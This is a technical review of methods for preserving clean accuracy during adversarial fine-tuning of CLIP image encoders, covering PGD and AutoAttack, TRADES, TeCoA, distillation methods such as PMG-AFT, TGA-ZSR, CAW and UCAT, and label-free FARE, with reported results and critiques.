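# Preserving pretrained clean performance during adversarial fine-tuning

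## What adversarial fine-tuning is and how much clean accuracy it costs

Adversarial fine-tuning makes a pretrained image model resistant to small input changes designed to make it fail. It trains the model further on images that an attack algorithm has altered in this way, after which similar alterations fool the model far less often. The model's accuracy on ordinary images usually drops, including on tasks that were not part of the fine-tuning.

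Since 2022, much of the research has dealt with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text. Many later systems process images with CLIP's encoder, so a weakness in the encoder affects them too. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, call CLIP a single point of failure for the multimodal assistants that rely on it. If adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder more robust but less accurate, its mistakes also carry over to these systems.

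### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let a classifier g assign a score gₖ(x) to each class k and pick the class with the highest score, and let x be an image that it correctly assigns to class c. Another valid image z is an adversarial example for x if

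arg maxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two images. The number ε is the perturbation budget. In most work on CLIP, d is the largest change to any single pixel value, which mathematicians write as the ℓ∞ distance. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value in the picture by up to four steps. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, judged perturbations of 2/255 completely imperceptible and thought that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255.

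Random noise of that size seldom matters. The attacker has to choose the direction of each change, and the standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attack then runs as follows:

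1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
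5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, y for the correct class and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 4/255 and the step is 1/255. From a random start at 102, a gradient that keeps pointing upwards takes the pixel to 103, then 104, then 105, which the projection returns to 104. "PGD-10" means ten such rounds. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name; the descent is on the negative of the loss.)

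Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD as a test. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

PGD turned out to be an unreliable way to measure robustness, though. Croce and Hein traced this to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss. A step size that suits one model may not suit another, and when a model is very confident, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero and the attack stops making progress. They demonstrated the gradient problem on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its logits by a constant. This changes none of the model's decisions, yet PGD, which had rarely succeeded against the original model, caused many more errors after the change.

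AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third is FAB, another gradient-based attack, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, not gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models. Any reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate that a stronger attack could lower.

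### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a training method by writing robustness as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that gives the current model the highest loss, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

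Adversarial fine-tuning with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as much computation as standard fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pretrained models. This is a strong reason to start from a pretrained model. Schlarmann and colleagues made two adversarial passes over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

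Adversarial training already lowered clean accuracy when researchers still trained their models from scratch. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports results for one network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy on clean images was 95.29% after ordinary training and 85.49% after adversarial training with Mądry's method.

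A toy example in the same paper shows that the data alone can create a conflict between clean and robust accuracy, regardless of the training method. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches at every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker with budget ε can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has worse clean accuracy but better robust accuracy, because it is wrong half the time with or without an attack. No classifier can match the first on clean accuracy and the second on robust accuracy. The example may not apply to photographs, since nobody expects a perturbation within 4/255 to turn a cat into a dog.

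Zhang and colleagues went on to split a model's robust error into two parts. One is its ordinary error on clean images. The other, the boundary error, counts the correct answers that sit so near a decision boundary that an attack can overturn them. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each. In the form that *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses, with f(x) for the probabilities that the model gives on a clean image and f(x′) for those on its perturbed version, it reads

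L = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ),

where CE is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution q departs from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images are the same, and it grows as they differ more. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed one, the divergence is 0.23 (with natural logarithms). If the attack instead changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76.

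Classic adversarial training computes its loss on perturbed images alone. TRADES also includes a loss on clean images, and the weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied that weight, which they write as 1/λ, from 0.1 to 5. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point over the same range, which they attribute to the easier task. The loss of clean accuracy therefore varies a great deal between tasks, and a single pair of clean and robust accuracies describes only one setting of β.

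### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP takes its classes as text, so a user can give it a new list at any time, whereas an ordinary classifier's list is fixed. CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn their inputs into embeddings, which are vectors in a shared space. Training on 400 million image–text pairs pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.

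To classify an image, the user writes one short text per class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then picks the class whose text embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the image embedding. The measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. As Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe it, the model scales these similarities by a temperature τ and passes them through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

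Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how an attack works. Let the text embeddings be (0.8, 0.6) for "a photo of a cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "a photo of a dog", both of length 1, and let the encoder map a picture of a cat to (5, 4), which has length 6.403. Then

- similarity to "cat": (5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 6.403 = 0.9995
- similarity to "dog": (5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8) / 6.403 = 0.968

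Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 magnifies this small gap, and the softmax gives "cat" about 96%. An attacker then runs PGD on the pixels, changing each by at most 1/255, and the image embedding moves to (4, 5). The two similarities swap, so "dog" gets the 96%. The picture looks the same to a person, and the text embeddings have not moved. The attacker needed only the class texts and the gradient of the image encoder.

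### Two settings and two meanings of clean performance

Studies of adversarial fine-tuning fall into two groups, and "clean accuracy" means something different in each.

In the zero-shot setting, researchers fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and then test it on other datasets it was not trained on, supplying their classes only as text. Clean performance is the average accuracy on the unperturbed images in those datasets. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of the original CLIP, which a user could have kept instead, to measure how much general ability survives fine-tuning. The choice of fine-tuning dataset also matters. Some methods use TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes weaker results on ImageNet to reusing settings from this smaller dataset.

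In the downstream setting, the engineer cares about one task and has training data for it, say a few thousand medical images to classify. The engineer replaces the pretrained model's output layer with a new linear classifier head and trains adversarially on the task. Full fine-tuning updates the whole network, including the head, while linear probing updates only the head. Clean performance is accuracy on the task's own unperturbed test images. Because the head is new, there is no earlier score to preserve, so the fair comparison is with the same pretrained model after ordinary fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* works in this setting, with six datasets and both the classic loss and TRADES. A model may do very well by this standard and still have lost most of its ability on other tasks, which the test does not measure.

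### TeCoA, the first supervised method for CLIP

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) started the zero-shot line of work by introducing TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). Mao and Yang explain that ordinary adversarial training matches each image to a one-hot label, an index with no meaning outside the task, so the robustness is limited to that task. TeCoA matches the perturbed image to the embedding of its class name, in the hope that the structure of language will extend robustness to classes not included in training.

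The loss is the cross-entropy of CLIP's own zero-shot classifier. For an image x with the correct class y, a perturbed version z and class texts t₁ to t_K, it is, leaving out the temperature,

L(y, z) = −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) )

PGD searches within the budget for the z that maximizes this loss, and the update changes the image encoder φ to reduce it. Training uses labelled images from ImageNet. The text encoder ψ stays frozen, so the text embeddings are the same as after CLIP's pretraining, and a user can still type in new class names after fine-tuning.

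Freezing the text encoder does not hold the image embeddings in place, because the loss compares each image only with the ImageNet class texts. In the two-dimensional example, training on "cat" and "dog" would move the images to the correct side of the line between those two texts, but it would not constrain their similarity with "a satellite photo of a forest". Schlarmann and colleagues say this is why TeCoA loses accuracy on other datasets.

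Mao and colleagues began with mild settings of two PGD steps, a budget of 1/255 and ten passes over the data. They reported that average robust accuracy over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets rose by more than 31 points. Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten PGD steps, two passes and a different optimiser, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* used their version of TeCoA as its baseline.

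### The size of the loss

The most useful measurements are from 2024, when Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with TeCoA at two perturbation budgets and tested it on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy with the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
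| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

The original model has no robustness at these budgets. TeCoA makes it much more robust but lowers average clean accuracy by 13.1 points at the smaller training budget and 18.9 at the larger. The losses on individual datasets range from slight to severe.

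Against attacks of 2/255 (middle column), the encoder trained on stronger attacks is slightly less accurate than the one trained at 2/255 because it has lower clean accuracy. It keeps 78% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 73% for the encoder trained at 2/255. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since an image the model misclassifies without an attack already counts as an error. Losing clean accuracy therefore eventually lowers robust accuracy too, so preserving clean accuracy is partly a way to improve robustness.

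On ImageNet itself, however, clean accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2% after TeCoA at 2/255, because TeCoA had trained on ImageNet's labels and the original CLIP had not. Testing only on the fine-tuning dataset would therefore have shown an improvement. ImageNet accuracy does not always rise. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that TeCoA lowered it from 67.41% to 52.38%, a larger drop than on the 15 zero-shot datasets, where the average fell from 62.54% to 53.58%.

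Other recent reruns show a similar drop in zero-shot clean accuracy. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained TeCoA on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder at a budget of only 1/255. Average clean accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 62.03% to 51.35%, while robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack rose from 0.05% to 32.17%. Clean accuracy therefore fell by more than ten points even at a quarter or half the budgets used in the 2024 study, but the two studies also differ in encoder, datasets and training settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the budget.

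Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of clean accuracy, and so about how to prevent it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, blame overfitting to the fine-tuning data. They still train on the labels but also keep the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of the original. Schlarmann and colleagues drop the labels and train the model to match the original image embeddings, a method they call FARE. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also limits how far the embeddings drift, but uses the original text encoder to set the limit for each image. Xing and colleagues think the damage comes from abandoning CLIP's pretraining data and objective, so they return to both. Other researchers propose changing the weights less, training fewer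 of them, beginning more gently or choosing a better starting model. If the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues describe holds for photographs, no fine-tuning method can make a model robust without losing some clean accuracy.

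## Keeping the class labels and distilling from the frozen original model

A pretrained model fine-tuned on a small dataset tends to improve on that dataset and get worse on others, which researchers call overfitting. Wang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned CLIP on unperturbed TinyImageNet images. Accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 56.03% to 58.59%, while the average over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, fell from 59.98% to 54.76%. With TeCoA, the average fell to 46.99%. Wang and colleagues argue that perturbed images lie far from the images CLIP learned from, so fitting them moves the model further from its original state.

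Their results only partly fit this explanation. TeCoA also lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet itself, to 48.83%, but a model that had simply overfitted to TinyImageNet should do well on it.

Their remedy keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher is often a larger network, but here the student and teacher start as identical copies of CLIP.

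### The PMG-AFT loss

The method is called PMG-AFT, for pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning. For each batch of labelled images, it works as follows:

1. PGD perturbs every image as in TeCoA, using only the student's gradients.
2. The student computes class probabilities for the perturbed image and for the clean one. The teacher computes them for the perturbed image only.
3. A loss with three terms compares these probabilities with the label and with each other.
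4. The update changes the student's image encoder to lower the loss. The teacher and the text encoder stay fixed.

Let x be the clean image, x′ its perturbed version and y the label. With p for the student's probabilities and p₀ for the teacher's, the loss is

L = CE( p(x′), y ) + α · KL( p(x′) ‖ p₀(x′) ) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ),

averaged over the batch, with α = β = 1 in the main experiments. The cross-entropy, or label term, is TeCoA's loss. The teacher term, weighted by α, keeps the student's prediction on the perturbed image close to the original model's prediction on the same image. The consistency term, weighted by β, does not involve the teacher. It makes the student answer alike on the perturbed and clean images, as the KL term in TRADES does, though with the two predictions in the opposite order.

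The teacher term adds to the label by discouraging confusions that the original CLIP would not make. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the teacher gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. One student gives 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another gives 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31. The cross-entropy is 0.51 for both, because it depends only on the probability of cat. The KL divergence is 0.33 for the first student and 0.82 for the second, which gives truck a much higher probability than the teacher does.

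### Why a teacher without robustness can still help

The original CLIP fails under attack, so its predictions on perturbed images cannot make the student robust. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports distilling a student from an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The student had a clean accuracy of 94.92%, compared with the teacher's 94.75%, but both had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under 20-step PGD. In PMG-AFT, the robustness therefore has to come from the label and consistency terms.

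The teacher's effect depends on whether a perturbation fools it too. At the first training step the two models are identical, so every attack affects both equally and the teacher term is zero. As the student changes, more of the perturbations computed against it should fail against the teacher, whose prediction then stays close to its prediction for the clean image. When a perturbation does fool the teacher, the teacher term pulls the student towards a wrong class while the label term pulls it towards the correct one. An ablation by Wang and colleagues fits this account: adding only the teacher term to TeCoA's loss raised average clean accuracy by 11.29 points, but robust accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 19.33% to 6.64%.

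Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that minimising the label and teacher terms maximises the mutual information between the two models' predictions. However, their derivation mistakenly expands the cross-entropy in the KL divergence, −Σ p log p₀, using an identity that holds for joint entropy, a different quantity that is also written H(P, Q). The case for the teacher term therefore rests on the experiments.

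In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) measured how often attacks on a student also work on its teacher, though they used robust teachers. On CIFAR-10, 98.1% of the attacks also worked on one teacher, and its student reached 52.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. For a much more robust teacher, 19.9% of the attacks worked, and its student reached 44.07%. They argue that a teacher unaffected by an attack gives near-certain answers, which act like hard labels and let the student overfit. Their method, SAAD, gives less weight to images whose attacks don't affect the teacher and adds distillation on clean images to recover clean accuracy.

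This finding does not apply directly to PMG-AFT, whose teacher is the original CLIP. An attack that transfers to the original CLIP usually makes its prediction wrong, whereas one that transfers to a robust teacher may only make the teacher less certain, and its prediction can still be right.

### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues used PMG-AFT to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder on TinyImageNet for ten passes with a perturbation budget of 1/255. They tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets, which ranged from pet breeds and aircraft to satellite and medical images. Across all 16 datasets, clean accuracy averaged 55.71%, 8.72 points above TeCoA and 4.27 below the original CLIP. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 31.95%, 4.99 points above TeCoA. PMG-AFT did worse than TeCoA on TinyImageNet by both measures, so its gains on the 15 zero-shot datasets alone were slightly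 larger, about 9.4 points in clean accuracy and 5.6 in robust accuracy. Each pass took 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA.

The robust accuracies in this test are too high. The original CLIP kept 17.38% under PGD-10, but Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) measured only 4.90% on the same 16 datasets with 100 PGD steps in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. When Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack, CLIP fell to 1.74%, TeCoA to 10.33% and PMG-AFT to 17.91%. PMG-AFT still had the highest robust accuracy of the three, but it was only slightly more than half of its PGD-10 figure.

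The supplement by Wang and colleagues reports how the two weights affect the result:

| Teacher weight α | Consistency weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TeCoA) | 0 | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| 1 | 0 | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| 2 | 1 | 57.20% | 29.45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.72% | 30.86% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| 1 | 2 | 54.19% | 32.52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.37% | 31.28% |

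The teacher term accounts for the whole gain in clean accuracy. Adding the consistency term at full weight then costs 2.6 points of clean accuracy and adds 3.5 points of robust accuracy. Changing the weights mostly moves the model along a trade-off curve. (For α = 1 and β = 2, the supplement prints an average robust accuracy of 31.52%, but the 16 figures behind it average 32.52%. The equal weights that Wang and colleagues chose as best for robustness may therefore not be.)

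They also tried other ways of comparing student and teacher. Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities gave a clean accuracy of 48.21%, and the same distance between the features of an earlier layer gave 38.32%. Cosine distance between those features gave 52.98%, which was still lower than with the KL divergence. Xing and colleagues later found that a feature-level term improved clean accuracy when they trained on web images.

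Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 instead of TinyImageNet reduced PMG-AFT's gain in clean accuracy over TeCoA to 0.73 points (56.68% against 55.95%), although its robust accuracy was still 4.71 points higher. TeCoA had lost only about four points of clean accuracy in this experiment, so distillation had little to restore. This small loss doesn't fit the overfitting explanation well. Wang and colleagues say that smaller datasets make overfitting more likely, but CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, half as many as TinyImageNet, and training on it reduced clean accuracy much less.

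The clean gain also shrank at larger budgets. With training and testing at 2/255 it was 5.98 points, and at 4/255 it was 2.38.

### The gain in other studies

Three other groups have trained TeCoA and PMG-AFT under their own settings. Yu and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, as did Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. Xing and colleagues used ImageNet. All three groups used the ViT-B/32 encoder and a budget of 1/255. The table gives PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA in percentage points.

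| Study | Fine-tuning dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | +8.72 | +7.58 |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | +0.79 | +4.23 |
| Lu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | +9.89 | −10.86 |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | +2.90 | +1.72 |

PMG-AFT had higher clean accuracy every time, but the gain varied by a factor of more than ten. The largest gain came with a heavy loss of robustness. In the rerun by Lu and colleagues, who used only AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks, PMG-AFT's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet was 8.22%, compared with 49.44% for TeCoA. The teacher term alone produced a similar pattern in the original ablation. The same loss can apparently lead to very different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, depending on details such as the learning rate and batch size.

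Distillation also does not stop the model from losing accuracy on familiar classes when the pictures look different from those in the fine-tuning data. Xing and colleagues tested their ImageNet-trained PMG-AFT model on datasets that share classes with ImageNet but contain different kinds of picture. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 61.74%, two points higher than the original CLIP's. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard to classify, accuracy fell from the original CLIP's 29.71% to 12.32%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, it fell from 33.28% to 21.47%.

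### Teaching from clean images

The teacher could look at the clean image instead, where no attack can mislead it. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, did this before the work on CLIP began. They trained a robust network so that its logits on a perturbed image matched an ordinary network's logits on the clean one. They reason that the clean image also lies within the perturbation budget. If even the worst perturbed version produces logits close to the ordinary network's, the clean version should too. (This holds strictly only if the attack maximises the distance between the logits, whereas theirs maximised cross-entropy.)

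"Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training" trains an ordinary network and a robust one together from scratch, so the ordinary network can adapt to what the robust one is able to learn. With this non-robust teacher, the robust network reached 88.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.55% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for TRADES.

In TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness), Yu and colleagues apply the idea to CLIP's attention maps, which show where in an image the model finds evidence for a class. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and computes a feature vector for each. Multiplying each vector by the text embedding of the correct class gives a score per patch, and the scores form the attention map A(x). The researchers noticed that attacks shift this map, for example from an animal's head to the background.

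With A for the student's map and A₀ for the frozen model's, the loss is

L = CE( p(x′), y ) + α · ‖A(x′) − A₀(x)‖₂ + β · ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖₂,

with α = 0.08 and β = 0.05 in the main experiments. The α term moves the map of the perturbed image back to where the original model's map was on the clean image. The β term keeps the student's map of the clean image from drifting.

Yu and colleagues reported an average clean accuracy of 56.44% and a robust accuracy of 42.09% under PGD-100. These were 9.84 and 9.58 points above their rerun of PMG-AFT, but the robustness advantage almost disappeared under AutoAttack. In their ablation, cross-entropy alone gave 44.97% clean and 29.45% robust accuracy. The α term raised these to 49.96% and 31.71%, and the β term to 56.48% and 41.96%. Surprisingly, most of the added robustness came from the β term, which uses only clean images.

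The text embedding does seem to matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced their maps with ones from Grad-CAM, a standard method that does not use the text in this way, clean accuracy was 45.02% and robust accuracy 29.47%, practically the same as with cross-entropy alone. Their own ablation suggests that the Grad-CAM version added nothing, though they took the result as support for their overall design because it was close to PMG-AFT's.

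The gains in clean accuracy were smaller in the 2026 reruns. TGA-ZSR scored 6.08 points higher than TeCoA in the tests by Lu and colleagues and 1.93 points higher in those by Xing and colleagues, but it scored lower than PMG-AFT in both.

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, returned to class probabilities. Their method, CAW, compares the student's prediction on the perturbed image with the teacher's on the clean one, and gives more weight to images that the student finds difficult:

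L = CE( p(x′), y ) + 2 · (1 − p_y(x′)) · KL( p(x′) ‖ p₀(x) ) + ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x′)‖₂

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, and φ and φ₀ are the student's and teacher's image encoders. If the student assigns the correct class a probability of 90% under attack, the KL term has a tenth of its full weight, and at 20% it has eight tenths. The last term compares the two encoders' embeddings of the perturbed image, so this method still uses the teacher's output on attacked images.

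Fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, CAW reached 53.75% clean accuracy over 15 datasets and 33.51% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT reached 47.28% and 31.55%, figures that Naghavian and Tavassolipour took from Yu and colleagues. In their ablation, the weighted KL term raised clean accuracy from 45.58% to 51.50%, and the embedding term raised it to 53.65%. CAW also used less memory than PMG-AFT, about 16.0 GB compared with 18.4 GB. The two methods differ in the teacher's input, the weighting and the embedding term, so the comparison does not establish that clean images are a better input for the teacher.

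Their table of clean accuracy omits TGA-ZSR, which would come out ahead at about 57.0% on the same 15 datasets. But that figure is not directly comparable with TGA-ZSR's AutoAttack result, because Yu and colleagues lowered β to 0.009 for that test.

### Consistency without a frozen teacher

Lu and colleagues dropped the frozen teacher and changed the consistency term instead. They first added to TeCoA's loss an ordinary KL divergence between the student's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Clean accuracy rose only from 43.83% to about 45%, whichever prediction came first in the divergence.

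They attribute the small effect to the softmax, which keeps the differences between similarities and discards their overall level. Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 with two class texts, and an attack lowers them to 0.20 and 0.10. The class probabilities stay the same, although the image now matches both texts less well. Their method, UCAT (uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning), converts each similarity into an amount of evidence for class k:

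aₖ(x) = exp( (cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) + 1) / 0.07 )

In the example, the attack reduces the evidence for both classes by a factor of about 4.2. The amounts aₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The ratios between them determine the average class probabilities, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. UCAT minimises

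L = CE( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( Dir(a(x′)) ‖ Dir(a(x)) ),

so the perturbed image has to match the clean one in total evidence as well as in class probabilities.

This raised average clean accuracy to 54.17% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.74% to 30.58%. Reversing the order of the two distributions lowered clean accuracy to 36.72%. UCAT does not use a frozen teacher, but its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the 53.72% that PMG-AFT reached in the same tests. However, UCAT was much less robust than TeCoA on two specialised datasets. Its robust accuracy was 29.51% on the medical images of PCAM, compared with 46.79% for TeCoA, and 2.26% on the satellite images of EuroSAT, compared with 11.42%. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's similarities are less reliable for such images even before fine-tuning, so the consistency term has less useful structure to preserve.

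## Matching the original image embeddings without labels

PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR, CAW and UCAT keep TeCoA's training on class labels and add terms to limit the damage. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this training causes the damage, because it lets the embeddings change in ways that ImageNet's classes don't reveal. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for vision-language models, instead credits TeCoA with using the class texts to maintain the link between images and text, which standard adversarial training breaks.

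FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) trains the image encoder to give a perturbed image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. The training uses no labels or text.

### Two objections to TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues first object that TeCoA trains on a fixed set of class texts, which lets image embeddings move freely relative to all other texts. Suppose the text embeddings for "cat", "dog" and "forest" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the original encoder maps a picture of a cat to (5, 4, 2). Its cosine similarities with the three texts are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30. Fine-tuning on "cat" and "dog" alone might move the embedding to (5, 4, 8), with similarities of 0.49, 0.39 and 0.78. "Cat" still scores higher than "dog", but a user who adds "forest" as a candidate gets the wrong answer. ImageNet's 1,000 class texts constrain the embedding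 more than two do, but the loss still has no term for any other text.

Their other objection is that TeCoA's loss doesn't constrain the length of the embedding. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so (5, 4, 2) and (50, 40, 20) give the same loss, and fine-tuning can stretch or shrink embeddings arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but vision-language assistants such as LLaVA pass CLIP's output to a language model without first scaling it to a standard length. An engineer could retrain the part that connects the two models, but Schlarmann and colleagues wanted an encoder that could replace the original without retraining.

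### The FARE loss

Let φ₀ be the frozen original encoder and φ the one in training. A robust replacement for φ₀ has to meet two requirements:

- On a clean image x, it should give nearly the original embedding: φ(x) ≈ φ₀(x).
- On every image z within the perturbation budget of x, it should give nearly the same embedding as on x: φ(z) ≈ φ(x).

Together these mean that φ(z) ≈ φ₀(x) for every allowed z. FARE's loss is the largest violation of this condition, measured as a squared distance:

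L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

PGD searches for the worst z, and the update then moves its embedding towards φ₀(x). At the start of training φ and φ₀ are identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at z = x. The attack therefore has to start from a random point within the budget.

The loss has no separate term for clean images, but it still limits how far their embeddings drift. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so z = x is one of the candidates in the maximum, and

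‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ L(x).

If the loss on an image is zero, the clean embedding has not moved. If the loss is 100, it may have moved by any distance from 0 to 10.

In practice the loss does not reach zero. The original embedding changes sharply under small perturbations, while the new one has to be almost constant within the budget around each image and still match the original at the centre. The encoder has to learn this for more than a million images in two passes. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the remaining distances on 500 ImageNet validation images, using a 100-step attack at 4/255:

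| Image encoder (ViT-L/14) | Mean squared drift on clean images | Mean squared distance under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

Both columns give the distance from the original clean embedding. On clean images, FARE's distance was between a sixth and a seventh of TeCoA's. Training FARE with the larger perturbation budget made its embeddings more stable under attack but moved the clean ones further from the originals. For the encoder trained at 4/255, the squared distance on clean images was more than half of that under attack, so much of the remaining error was present without any perturbation.

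Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's losses on other tasks to its large drift. The drift figures may overstate the effect on zero-shot classification, though, because they include changes in embedding length, which cosine similarity ignores.

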